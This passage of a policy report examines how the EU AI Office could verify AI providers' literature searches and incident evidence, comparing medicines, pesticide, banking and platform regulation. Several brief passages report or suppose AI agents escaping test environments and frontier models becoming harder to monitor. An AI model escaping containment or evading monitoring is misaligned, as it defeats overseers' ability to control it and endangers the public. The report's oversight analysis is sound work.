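Companies must also submit periodic safety update reports, which reassess a medicine's benefits and risks in light of all the evidence. By default, these are due every six months for the first two years on the market, every year for the next two, and every three years after that, though the EU can set different dates for individual substances. Authorities assess reports on the same substance together, even from different companies. This has caused difficulties for medicines that national authorities approved, according to the European Medicines Agency's *Explanatory Note to GVP Module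 VII* (2026).

### A harm that trials missed and a warning that came to nothing

Tamsulosin, a medicine for enlarged prostates, shows how the literature can reveal a harm that trials were not designed to find. It went on sale in the United States in 1997. In 2005 two American eye surgeons reported that the iris became floppy and the pupil narrowed during cataract operations on men who took it. They found this complication in 10 of the 16 tamsulosin users whose records they reviewed. The medicine's trials had measured urinary symptoms, and a larger trial of the same kind would probably have missed it too, because nobody would have been watching the participants' eyes during surgery. Surgeons can now ask patients about the medicine and prepare for the complication.

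The case of benfluorex, sold in France as Mediator, shows that reports of harm are of little use unless someone acts on them. A French doctor reported a case of heart valve damage in 1999, but the medicine stayed on the French market until 2009. In 2021 a Paris court convicted its manufacturer, Servier, of aggravated deception and manslaughter, and fined the French medicines agency for acting too late.

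### Environmental impact assessments

Before building a motorway or a large power station in the EU, a developer has to assess the project's environmental effects. *Directive 2014/52/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014) defines this assessment as a process that includes the developer's report, consultations and an examination by the competent authority. The authority then reaches a reasoned conclusion and takes it into account when deciding whether to approve the project.

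The report must reflect current knowledge and methods of assessment. It describes the present state of the environment, how the environment would probably develop without the project, the reasonable alternatives and the project's likely significant effects. The developer can ask the authority in advance what the report should cover and in how much detail, and must then follow the authority's opinion. Measure 3.1 has no such step, so a Signatory may finish its search before learning what the AI Office considers appropriate.

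The description of how things would develop without the project resembles the baseline for marginal risk. But the developer must also consider how the project's effects add to those of other existing or approved projects. If the same rule applied to the five AI companies that each added ten successful attacks a year, the fifth would have to describe the combined effect of all 50 attacks, not only the effect of its own ten.

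The directive requires one assessment per project rather than repeated searches, although since the 2014 amendments member states have had to arrange for the monitoring of significant adverse effects. As checks on the evidence, competent experts must prepare the report, the authority must have or be able to obtain the expertise to examine it, and the public must have at least 30 days to comment. When the authority approves a project, it has to explain how it dealt with the comments, whereas lay people consulted under Measure 3.1 have no comparable right.

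The directive requires competent and qualified experts but, according to eia.nl's *ESIA profile*, does not specify further what this means. The developer normally chooses and pays the experts, and consultants who often find serious problems may get less work.

The quality of the reports has improved but remained uneven. Barker and Wood, who evaluated the system in eight EU countries, found that the share of satisfactory reports rose from about half in the early 1990s to about 70% a few years later, roughly a decade after the original directive. The gain suggests that developers and authorities learned from experience. These figures are old, and they measure whether a report covered the right subjects in adequate depth, not whether it predicted the effects correctly.

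Some developers have also divided a large project into smaller ones that did not need an assessment. The Court of Justice of the EU has ruled that developers must not defeat the directive's purpose by splitting projects. The same reasoning would support comparing each new AI model with the original safe reference model, not only with its predecessor.

### The ten-year rule for pesticide literature

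Pesticide law's duty to submit scientific literature is closer to Measure 3.1. Article 8(5) of Regulation (EC) No 1107/2009 requires a company that applies for approval of an active substance to include peer-reviewed open literature on side effects on health, the environment or species that the pesticide is not meant to kill. The duty covers literature published in the ten years before the company submits its dossier.

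EFSA, the EU's food safety authority, published guidance in 2011 that bases a company's literature search on the methods of systematic reviews. Under this guidance, the company reports its search terms, the search dates, the number of records at each stage, and its reasons for excluding studies it read in full.

The search takes place when a company applies for approval or renewal. A first approval lasts up to ten years and a renewal up to fifteen, but a company must immediately report new information about potentially harmful effects. One member state's authority drafts an assessment of the dossier, and EFSA organises a public consultation and a review by the other member states.

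These requirements have not prevented omissions. In 2014 Pesticide Action Network Europe, a campaign group, compared seven dossiers with the studies it could find in a public database. It reported that the dossiers contained only about a quarter of the relevant studies. A company could dispute which studies were relevant, but with a published search record the dispute can at least be about particular papers.

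Unpublished studies are harder to find. In 2023 Mie and Rudén checked whether companies had given EU authorities the same animal studies on brain development that they had submitted in the United States. Nine of the 35 studies were missing from the EU dossiers. Some companies replied that EU rules at the time had not required them to submit the studies. No literature search would have found these studies, because the companies had commissioned them and never published them.

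An authority may also rely too heavily on a company's description of the literature. In a 2019 study for members of the European Parliament, Weber and Burtscher examined Germany's assessment of the weedkiller glyphosate. They found that about half of the text in the chapters on published studies came from the companies' application without proper attribution. The German authority responded that it had checked the companies' descriptions and adopted them where it agreed. Even so, readers could not easily tell which judgements were the authority's own.

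Since March 2021, EU law has required companies and laboratories to notify the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) of the studies they commission to support an application before those studies begin. If a company leaves a notified study out of its dossier without a valid reason, the application is invalid. EFSA also publishes the dossier and asks the public whether other relevant data exist. A similar register for AI could cover uplift trials and other large studies, and would show which had started but never produced a public result.

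### Loss data in banking

Operational risk is the risk that a bank loses money through failed processes, staff, systems or outside events, such as fraud or a computer breakdown. Under the international Basel II rules of 2004, a bank could use its own model to calculate how much capital to hold against this risk, if its supervisor approved. This was the advanced measurement approach, and the model had to use four kinds of evidence:

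- The bank's own losses, normally over at least five years
- Losses at other banks
- Scenarios in which experts estimated the size and frequency of rare events
- Factors in the business environment and internal controls, such as staff turnover or weaknesses that auditors had found

Loss data from other banks was necessary because few banks have experienced a catastrophic fraud themselves, just as few AI companies have had a serious breach. In 2002 a group of banks founded ORX, a consortium whose members submit records of losses above €20,000 in a common format and receive anonymous data in return. Other databases contain losses reported in the press and court records.

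A loss at a large bank may be a poor guide to what could happen at a small one, so analysts scale it. One formula is

scaled loss = original loss × (own revenue / other bank's revenue)^k.

If a bank with revenue of €50 billion loses €100 million, a bank with revenue of €5 billion would scale that loss to €10 million with an exponent of k = 1, and to €56 million with k = 0.25. Research on bank losses has generally favoured values well below 1, because a bank's size explains little of the size of a fraud and has more effect on the number of frauds. The same may be true of AI companies. A developer that runs a tenth as many agents as a rival might expect a tenth as many breaches, but each could do as much damage as one of the rival's.

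Public loss databases also have a reporting bias, because journalists mainly cover large losses. The table gives an invented example.

| Size of each loss | True number | Chance that it becomes public | Number in the database |
|---|---|---|---|
| €1 million | 1,000 | 5% | 50 |
| €10 million | 100 | 30% | 30 |
| €100 million | 10 | 90% | 9 |

The database contains only 8% of the losses, and these average €14 million, compared with €2.7 million for all losses. An analyst who used the database without correction would think losses were much rarer and larger than they are. A consortium reduces this bias because its members also report losses that never became public. It can't remove the bias completely, since some banks don't join and members may classify the same event differently.

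A bank that combines data sources can also count a loss twice. If it contributes to a consortium, the shared data will include its own losses, and a famous fraud may also be in a press database. The bank has to remove these duplicates before it fits a model.

### Why regulators dropped the banks' models

The Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, proposed withdrawing the advanced measurement approach in 2016 and confirmed the withdrawal in 2017. It considered the approach too complex, and banks' methods varied too widely for anyone to compare the results. In January 2025 the EU replaced the approach with a standard formula based mainly on the size of a bank's business.

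The main statistical problem was that a bank had to estimate the losses it would exceed in only one year out of a thousand, often from five or ten years of records. Suppose a bank has 20 losses above €100,000 a year, and the chance that one of them exceeds x euros is (100,000/x)^α. It would then expect a single loss larger than

100,000 × 20,000^(1/α)

about once in a thousand years. If α is 1.2, this is about €380 million. But five years of data contain only 100 losses, and the 90% interval for α would run from about 1.0 to 1.4. At 1.0 the figure is €2 billion, and at 1.4 it is about €120 million.

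External losses and scenarios could narrow this range, but banks had to decide how much weight to give them. A bank that wanted to hold less capital had a reason to prefer methods that gave a lower result, and its supervisor could seldom prove that another method was better. An AI company that estimates the probability of a mass-casualty attack under Measure 3.4 has the same freedom and far less data. The AI Office should therefore expect large differences between companies' estimates even if they all gather the same evidence.

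The evidence remained useful after the models lost their regulatory role. Larger EU banks must still keep loss records, and banks continue to exchange data through ORX. A record of how a fraud got past three controls can help another bank improve its own controls, even if nobody can use it to estimate a one-in-a-thousand-year loss. AI companies can use incident reports in the same way.

### What Measure 3.1 lacks

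The table compares the older duties with Measure 3.1.

| Duty | How often | Standard record | Shared data | Does the authority search? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines | Literature weekly, safety reports every six months to three years by default | Case reports in a common format | EudraVigilance | Yes, for about 400 substance groups |
| Environmental assessment | Once per project, then monitoring where necessary | A report with required contents | No common database of effects | No general duty, but it must have or obtain expertise |
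| Pesticides | At application and renewal | Search terms, results and reasons for exclusion | Published dossiers | It asks the public for missing data |
| Banks' own models, until 2024 | Continuous loss records | Common loss categories | Voluntary consortia and commercial databases | No |
| Measure 3.1 | No fixed interval | None | None | No duty to |

A fixed interval would be the easiest feature to copy. The Code sets no deadline for the search, though it sets deadlines for some other duties. Under Measure 1.3, for example, a company must review its Framework at least every 12 months after it places a model on the market, according to the Future of Life Institute's edition. If papers appear at a steady rate, a company that searches every six months learns of a new one after three months on average, compared with three or four days for a company that searches weekly. Automatic alerts make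 a weekly search easy, so the company could run one for new incidents and trials between full literature reviews.

Even with a set search interval, a company can run the same poor search every week. EFSA's record of search terms and exclusions would help. The company has to keep the record as it searches, because web pages change and staff forget why they rejected a paper. The Code's recital on serious incidents makes a similar point, that companies may lose or overwrite information they don't record early.

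A shared database would help most with incidents. The medicines system lets a company see reports that others have submitted about its substances, whereas incident reports to the AI Office are confidential. ORX shows that competitors can also exchange sensitive records if an independent body removes the names and everyone uses the same categories. For AI, the common fields could include the type of harm, the tools the model had, which safeguard failed and how someone noticed the incident.

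A central literature search would save less work for AI than it does for medicines, because it would serve perhaps 5 to 15 providers instead of 4,000 companies. The greater benefit would be that every provider starts from the same evidence. If the AI Office ran the search, providers would also have to consider the results when they identify risks.

But if every company relied on one search, they would all miss the same papers. Suppose the central search finds 95% of the relevant papers, while five companies searching independently find 80% each. Any one company would do better with the central search, but the five companies' pooled results would miss only 0.03% of the papers (0.2⁵). In practice the companies would use similar databases and search terms, so the advantage of pooling would be smaller. The EMA's arrangement is a reasonable compromise because the agency runs one good search of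 the main sources and companies remain responsible for everything else.

### Where the comparison fails

The older duties depend on the product changing little. A 2016 paper on ibuprofen still concerns the substance that patients take today. This stability is why a ten-year literature window makes sense for pesticides and why the interval between medicine safety reports can grow to three years. In AI, most studies from three years ago tested models that few people still use. A ten-year window would bring in thousands of obsolete results, although it would still suit research on how long hospitals take to recover from an attack.

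An AI company also cannot search less often just because its model has been on the market for two years without a known incident, since new tools can still make the model more dangerous.

The small number of AI providers makes pooled reports harder to keep anonymous and the PRR less reliable. A bank can stay anonymous among ORX's many members, but if only six companies sell capable agents, the others may guess which one reported that 1,200 agents had escaped. If the AI Office used the PRR to check whether self-harm made up an unusual share of the incident reports about one chatbot, a single popular rival could account for most of the comparison group. If that rival had the same fault, the ratio would be close to 1. This is less likely in medicine, where the comparison group includes thousands of other products.

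The hardest difference to overcome is the lack of outcome data. When a patient has a serious reaction, a doctor can usually find out which medicines the patient took. A hospital hit by ransomware can identify itself and describe the damage, but it may not know whether the criminals used AI, let alone which model. Under Module VI, its report would then be invalid because it would not name a suspected product. The police might recover the criminals' chat records months later, and an AI company might find the conversations in its logs if it knew when to look. A pooled database would therefore have to accept incomplete reports and let the police, hospitals and AI companies add to the same case over time.

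AI companies have a better reason than drug companies to keep part of their evidence out of a public database, because the details of an attack can help other criminals, while a medicine does not become more harmful when its side effects are published. The platform risk assessments required by the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online services, raise a similar problem.

For the worst harms, there may be no outcomes to collect. Banks had thousands of recorded losses, each with an amount in euros, and their models still did not produce comparable results. For AI catastrophes, near misses, laboratory trials and expert judgement have to replace loss data. Better search records and shared incident reports would make that evidence easier to examine, but they would not give companies past outcomes to test their estimates against.

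## How the AI Office can check the evidence gathering

Because there are few past cases of the worst AI harms, the AI Office can seldom check a company's estimate against what later happens. It has to examine how the company gathered and used its evidence. Under the Code, the AI Office can see a lot of detail about model evaluations, but much less about literature searches, incident reviews and expert panels.

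### What the Model Report has to contain

Measure 7.3 of the European Commission's chapter says that a company documenting its risk assessment must explain how it ran and scored each relevant evaluation, and include at least five random samples of the inputs and outputs. The AI Office can ask for more samples, so it can check whether a company's account of a hacking test, for example, matches what the model did.

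The company must describe the results of its risk identification and analysis and "any information relevant to understanding them", but there is no separate item for external evidence. Several compulsory items cover it indirectly. For example, the company has to describe how it looked for risks beyond the four specified ones, explain its assumptions about how people will use the model, and justify its estimates of probability and severity.

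In the hospital scenario, the report might state that the company expects 100 attempted attacks a year, based on police data and an expert panel. An inspector reading this might not learn which databases the staff searched, how many experts declined to take part, or whether one panelist expected 1,000 attacks. The company could argue that nobody needs these details to understand the result. That is a poor reason to leave out the range of the experts' estimates, since a median alone can hide wide disagreement, but a better reason to leave out a list of rejected papers.

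### What a company could reconstruct afterwards

Measure 10.1 requires a company to keep detailed, up-to-date descriptions of the model's architecture, its integration into AI systems, its evaluations and its safety mitigations, and to retain them for at least ten years after the model's release. The company must also "keep track of" the processes, measures and key decisions in its risk assessment, and of why it chose any particular method it relies on to show compliance.

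External evidence falls under this looser second duty. The company doesn't have to keep the information in one place and may compile it when the AI Office asks. The ten-year period appears in the text before the second duty, so a company could argue that no fixed period applies to its search records. Incident records are an exception because Measure 9.4 requires companies to keep them for at least five years.

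Providers may compile records later, but they may not invent them. The table shows what an inspector could still expect to find a year after the search.

| Question | Likely to survive | Hard to recover |
|---|---|---|
| What did the staff search for? | Database histories, exported reference lists, conversations with AI research tools | The results of an ordinary web search on that day |
| Why did they reject a study? | Screening files, if they kept any | Reasons that nobody wrote down |
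| What did criminals advertise? | Dated copies of forum pages | Posts deleted before anyone copied them |
| What did the experts think? | Contracts, questionnaires, written estimates | Remarks in an unrecorded call |
| What changed as a result? | Earlier versions of scenarios and test plans | Options that a meeting discussed and dropped |

A language model could write a convincing search protocol in minutes, so an inspector should give more weight to dates than to presentation. One easy safeguard is a hash, a short code calculated from a file. If anyone alters the file, its hash changes. A company could send the AI Office the hash of its search log with the Model Report and keep the log itself. If the AI Office later asked for the log, it could use the hash to confirm that nobody had altered the log since. The hash would not show that the log was accurate.

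### The powers in force since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand information, test models, require corrective measures and impose fines, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The power to request information is the most useful for checking external evidence. Under Article 91, the Commission can ask for a provider's documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance. According to the summary on the European Commission's *Article 91* page, the AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider before sending a request, which must specify its legal basis, its purpose, the information required and a deadline. The AI Office could request the search log, the incidents the provider considered and each expert's individual estimate.

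Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model if the information it has received is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk. The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, in force since 10 August 2026, sets out how providers must grant access and how the Commission selects independent experts. These evaluations test models, but they can also expose a poor literature search. Suppose a published paper describes a technique that raises a model's success rate in simulated attacks from 5% to 30%. If the provider reported 5% and the AI Office gets 30% with that technique, the provider either missed the paper or ignored it, and a request for information could establish which.

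The Commission seems unable to use Article 93 just to make a provider repeat a literature review, although it could press for this in a dialogue. As adopted in 2024, the article lets the Commission request measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, but that provision does not mention Article 55. For systemic risks, the Commission can request mitigations after an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. It can also request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

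Under Article 90, the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts who support the AI Office, can send the Office a "qualified alert". It can do so only if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level or meets the conditions for classification as a model with systemic risk. A careless search is not a ground for an alert, but a panel member who knows of research that contradicts a company's public summary could raise one about the risk the company overlooked. The panel can also ask the Commission to request information the panel needs for its own work.

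Finally, Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, 3% would exceed €9 billion, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. The same ceiling applies to companies that ignore a request for information or refuse access to a model. Lawfare gives a lower ceiling for these companies, 1% or €7.5 million, but Mondaq attributes those figures to Article 99(5), which concerns AI systems, and gives the same ceiling as Article 101 for general-purpose models.

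The Commission can fine a company for breaching the AI Act, but not for breaching the voluntary Code. A shallow search under Measure 3.1 can therefore lead to a fine only if it means that the company failed to assess its systemic risks under Article 55. The Commission would have to show both that failure and intent or negligence, which is difficult if the only problem is that the company's search missed a paper.

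A false answer to a request is easier to prove. If a company claims to have searched three databases but its account histories show it searched only one, the Commission doesn't need to decide whether one database was "appropriate". Detailed requests for records are useful partly because they commit the company to checkable facts.

### The first requests for information

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president responsible for technology, disclosed the first requests in an interview published on 26 August 2026 in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. She said the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, gives the date as Monday 24 August, which fits her account.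 Mondaq's date of 29 August, mentioned earlier, is therefore too late for the first requests. Virkkunen posted about the Commission's action on LinkedIn on the weekend of 29 August, which may explain the confusion.

The Commission did not name the recipients. On 1 September it confirmed that it had contacted more than 30 companies, and a spokesman said the questions mostly concerned safety and copyright (The Star, *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*, 2026). The companies are in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, 2026). Euractiv and Mondaq, however, link the figure of more than 30 only to copyright and training data. Virkkunen said that not every provider had received a request, because the Commission had already been in close contact with some. Probably far fewer than 30 companies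 had to answer questions about systemic risk.

The safety questions covered how companies protect models against theft by people or AI, what access they give external evaluators, and how they monitor models after release. The Commission also asked how companies take account of safety recommendations from outside, which is the closest any reported question came to external evidence. None of the accounts mentions literature reviews, incident databases, forecasts or expert panels. However, the questionnaires are not public, and Mätzler reports that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55, some of which may have covered these sources.

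Mätzler also gives the document's title, "Simple request for information". In some areas of EU law, including the rules on online platforms, a company may ignore a simple request but not a request by formal decision. Mondaq describes the same distinction for AI systems under the AI Office's exclusive supervision. Article 91, which covers general-purpose models, provides for only one kind of request, and Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply with it. Euractiv reports that companies are legally obliged to answer, but that the Commission would send a second request before a company that didn't answer risked a fine. The August requests were therefore probably binding, despite their title.

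This gradual approach matches the Commission's published guidance. The AI Office had mainly used technical compliance dialogues with companies and expected these to intensify after August, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*.

ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that the companies had replied by early November and that the AI Office was analysing their answers. On 6 November it sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about their agents' escapes from test environments. Virkkunen said that both had reported incidents as required, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. Uuk notes that the Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. The companies' answers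 on how they had changed their risk assessments could show how evidence leads to a decision, although the incidents involved their own models.

Some reports, including Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, describe these steps as an investigation. But in November, Virkkunen still spoke of opening an investigation as a possible next step. Punto Informatico also quotes a Commission official as saying that the AI Act does not apply while a model is being tested, but applies if the model escapes and affects the EU market. A company might dispute this interpretation if the AI Office asked for the evidence behind a model the company never released.

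### Staff, experts and complaints

Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that the AI Office had more than 140 staff before enforcement began, just over 40 of them in its AI safety unit. The chairs who drafted the safety chapter had endorsed a call for 100 staff in that unit and 200 to implement the whole Act. They also warned that the Commission would lose specialists to bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute if it kept to its usual pay and recruitment rules.

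The AI Office can also draw on outsiders. The Scientific Panel has 60 members, and Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, is Lead Scientific Adviser, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. In November the AI Office presented a review of technological developments, including capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research, to the AI Act's Advisory Forum, Uuk reports. The AI Office therefore now does at least part of the work that the chairs had said was nobody's job. The review could also help staff recognise what a company's search has missed.

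Three reporting channels could reveal gaps that documents don't show, but Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes limits on who can use them. The public complaint tool excludes the duties in Articles 53 to 55, so a researcher who believes a company ignored her study can't use it. Businesses that build on a general-purpose model have a separate channel for complaints about those duties, but they will rarely know how the provider searched for evidence.

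The whistleblower tool is the most promising of the three. An employee can send a report and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox without revealing who she is. She might say that her team wrote its literature review after the company had decided to release the model. The AI Office could then ask for the review's version history.

In an open letter to EU leaders in November, The Future Society and other organisations argued that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations and that the EU should build the capacity to verify those declarations. According to Uuk, their examples were computing power and evaluation results. External evidence is easier to verify than either in one respect, because much of it is public and an inspector can look for it without access to the model.

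### Checking the process and checking its quality

Suppose two companies assess the hospital scenario. Each has a written procedure, a dated log and a manager's signature. The first company's staff read 60 papers and 15 incident reports, while the second's read the first six papers they found. Both would pass if the AI Office checked only whether a process exists.

Measure 8.1 already requires companies to make someone responsible for assurance, which means checking the risk process and reporting to the board or another independent body. An internal auditor could confirm that staff followed the procedure. But the auditor or the AI Office would have to compare the search with something outside the company's file to find out whether it was thorough. Four tests could make this comparison. The staff times below are rough assumptions for one company and one risk.

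The AI Office could first pick ten of, say, 60 logged database searches at random, repeat them with the original date limits, and compare the results. If the company had misdescribed 12 of the 60, the sample would include at least one of them 91% of the time. This check might take three days, but it works poorly for ordinary web searches, whose results change constantly. A company could also pass it by logging perfect searches and never reading the results, or by logging only the searches that produced reassuring papers. The AI Office should therefore also read some of the papers that the company rejected.

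A second test is whether the company found known studies and incidents. The AI Office would prepare a confidential list of perhaps 20 items for each risk, each made public at least a month before the company completed its Model Report. The list for biological risks would include the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, and the list for cyber offence would include the attack on Hugging Face. If a company had found 15 of the 20, its estimated success rate would be 75%, with a 95% interval from 51% to 91%. Because so few items make this estimate imprecise, the inspector should give more weight to which five the company missed.

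Preparing each list might take 15 days, and checking a company against it one day. Well-known items are easier to find than obscure ones, so the test will tend to overstate how thorough the company's search was. A company could also copy all 1,451 references from the *International AI Safety Report* into its file. To prevent this, the AI Office should count an item only if the file records what the company concluded from it. It should also replace some items each time, because staff move between companies and talk.

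The third test traces a finding to a decision. Financial auditors check records in both directions, from a receipt to the accounts and from an entry in the accounts back to its receipt. For the hospital scenario, an inspector could start with a report that criminals used 100 million tokens in an attack and check whether the company raised the token limit in its own tests. She could also start with the company's estimate of 100 attacks a year and ask for the data behind it. The test might take three days, including interviews. A company could game the test by attaching a supporting paper to a decision it had already made, so the inspector needs to compare the date of the evidence with the date of the decision.

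Finally, the AI Office can compare different companies' files on the same risk, which no company can do. Suppose five files on hospital attacks contain 50 relevant public sources between them. If four companies found 30 to 35 each and the fifth found nine, the AI Office would have reason to ask the fifth why it found so few. Confidentiality rules prevent the AI Office from passing on one company's unpublished findings, but it can ask another company about a public source. If every company used the same format, the comparison might take a day per file. However, companies can all miss the same sources. If they hired the same consultant or settled on the same thin search, their files would look alike, and only an independent list of sources would reveal the gaps.

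The four tests would take eight days in total for each company and risk. Ten companies with four specified risks each would take 320 days a year, and the lists would take another 60. At 220 working days per person, that is fewer than two full-time staff, or about three and a half if the AI Office repeated everything every six months. Even if these assumptions are too low by half, the work is affordable. Finding the right people is harder, because people who can notice a missing virology paper are also the people the AI Office needs for model evaluations and incident reports.

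### Audits of online platforms

The EU's closest precedent is the Digital Services Act (DSA), which requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess their systemic risks every year. They must keep the supporting documents for at least three years, a clearer duty than the one in Measure 10.1. They must also pay for an independent audit of their compliance every year.

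The Commission's rules for these audits direct the auditor to examine how the platform identified its risks, which sources of information it used, and whether it tested its assumptions with the groups most affected. An inspector could ask almost the same questions about Measure 3.1. The platform must then publish its risk assessment, the audit report, and information about any consultations it held.

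The first reports appeared in late November 2024. In March 2025 the DSA Civil Society Coordination Group, a network of campaign and research organisations, published an analysis of them. The group found that platforms had paid too little attention to risks created by their own design, provided little data for judging their mitigations, and shown few signs of meaningful consultation. Platforms may remove confidential information before publication, so the full versions could contain some of what the group found missing. Still, annual audits had not led platforms to produce assessments that informed readers considered thorough.

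The design of the audits is part of the explanation. The platform chooses and pays the auditor, and supplies the benchmarks it uses to judge its own compliance. A single failed obligation also makes the overall opinion negative, so readers can learn little from that opinion about the quality of the risk assessment.

In July 2025, the Commission announced a preliminary finding that the online marketplace Temu had relied in its risk assessment on general information about the industry instead of details about its own marketplace. The Commission had used mystery shoppers, who found unsafe baby toys and small electronics. The case is a warning to AI companies that even extensive external evidence can't replace evidence about their own products. It also shows that a regulator can test an assessment by collecting a small amount of evidence itself.

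In February 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had not adequately assessed how its design could harm users' wellbeing. TikTok had carried out an assessment, but according to the Commission it had disregarded important signs of compulsive use, such as the time that children spend on the app at night. The Commission was therefore judging how thorough the assessment was. The finding came two years after the Commission opened proceedings, and a company could release several generations of AI models in that time.

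Missing assessments are much quicker to deal with. In April 2024 the Commission opened proceedings against TikTok for launching a rewards programme in France and Spain without first assessing the risks, and by August TikTok had committed to withdrawing it permanently. The Commission's first fine under the DSA, €120 million for X in December 2025, also concerned clearer duties. It covered misleading verification badges, the advertising database and researchers' access to data, not the depth of X's risk assessment.

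The Commission still often begins by asking whether an assessment exists. On 2 December 2026 it asked Apple, Google and Meta about apps that create fake nude images, including whether the companies had assessed the risk of fuelling gender-based violence, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). That is a sensible opening question, but it helps in judging thoroughness only if the Commission then requests the evidence.

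### Minimum searches, shared evidence or discretion

The AI Office could avoid much of this difficulty by requiring a minimum search, such as a monthly search of four named databases for each specified risk. The Office could then establish a breach in an afternoon, and careful companies would no longer have to compete with ones that saved time by searching less. Older regulations, particularly for medicines, show that companies can comply with such rules.

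A fixed minimum also tends to become the most that companies do. A compliance team that has searched the four databases has little reason to search a fifth, even if it holds the best evidence on hospital attacks. The chapter's recital on innovation supports leaving companies some discretion, because it recognises alternative methods that achieve equal or better safety more efficiently. Companies also know things about their users and products that a regulator would struggle to turn into a search rule.

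The AI Office could publish the sources behind its review of capabilities and incidents as a shared evidence base. Like a central literature search, this would give every company the same starting point, but it would leave companies free to search further. It would help smaller companies in particular. However, a published source cannot be used to test whether a company can find evidence on its own. The AI Office would need to keep its confidential list separate from the published one, and compare companies' files only on sources that are not on the published list.

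Relying on the regulator's knowledge is also risky. Virkkunen admitted that the Commission learned of some incidents from the press, which suggests that an official list would have gaps. A company that missed an incident should not be able to defend itself by pointing out that the AI Office missed it too.

The best compromise is probably for the AI Office to prescribe what companies record but not how they search. For each specified risk, a company would record the details in the disclosure template suggested earlier, along with the main material it rejected. The AI Office could do this through guidance, since the chapter's recital on interpretation requires Signatories to read the Code together with any guidance on the AI Act. Guidance could not add a wholly new duty, but it could explain what "keep track of" means in Measure 10.1. A company could still use an unusual search method if its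 records were good enough for someone else to test the method against the AI Office's list.
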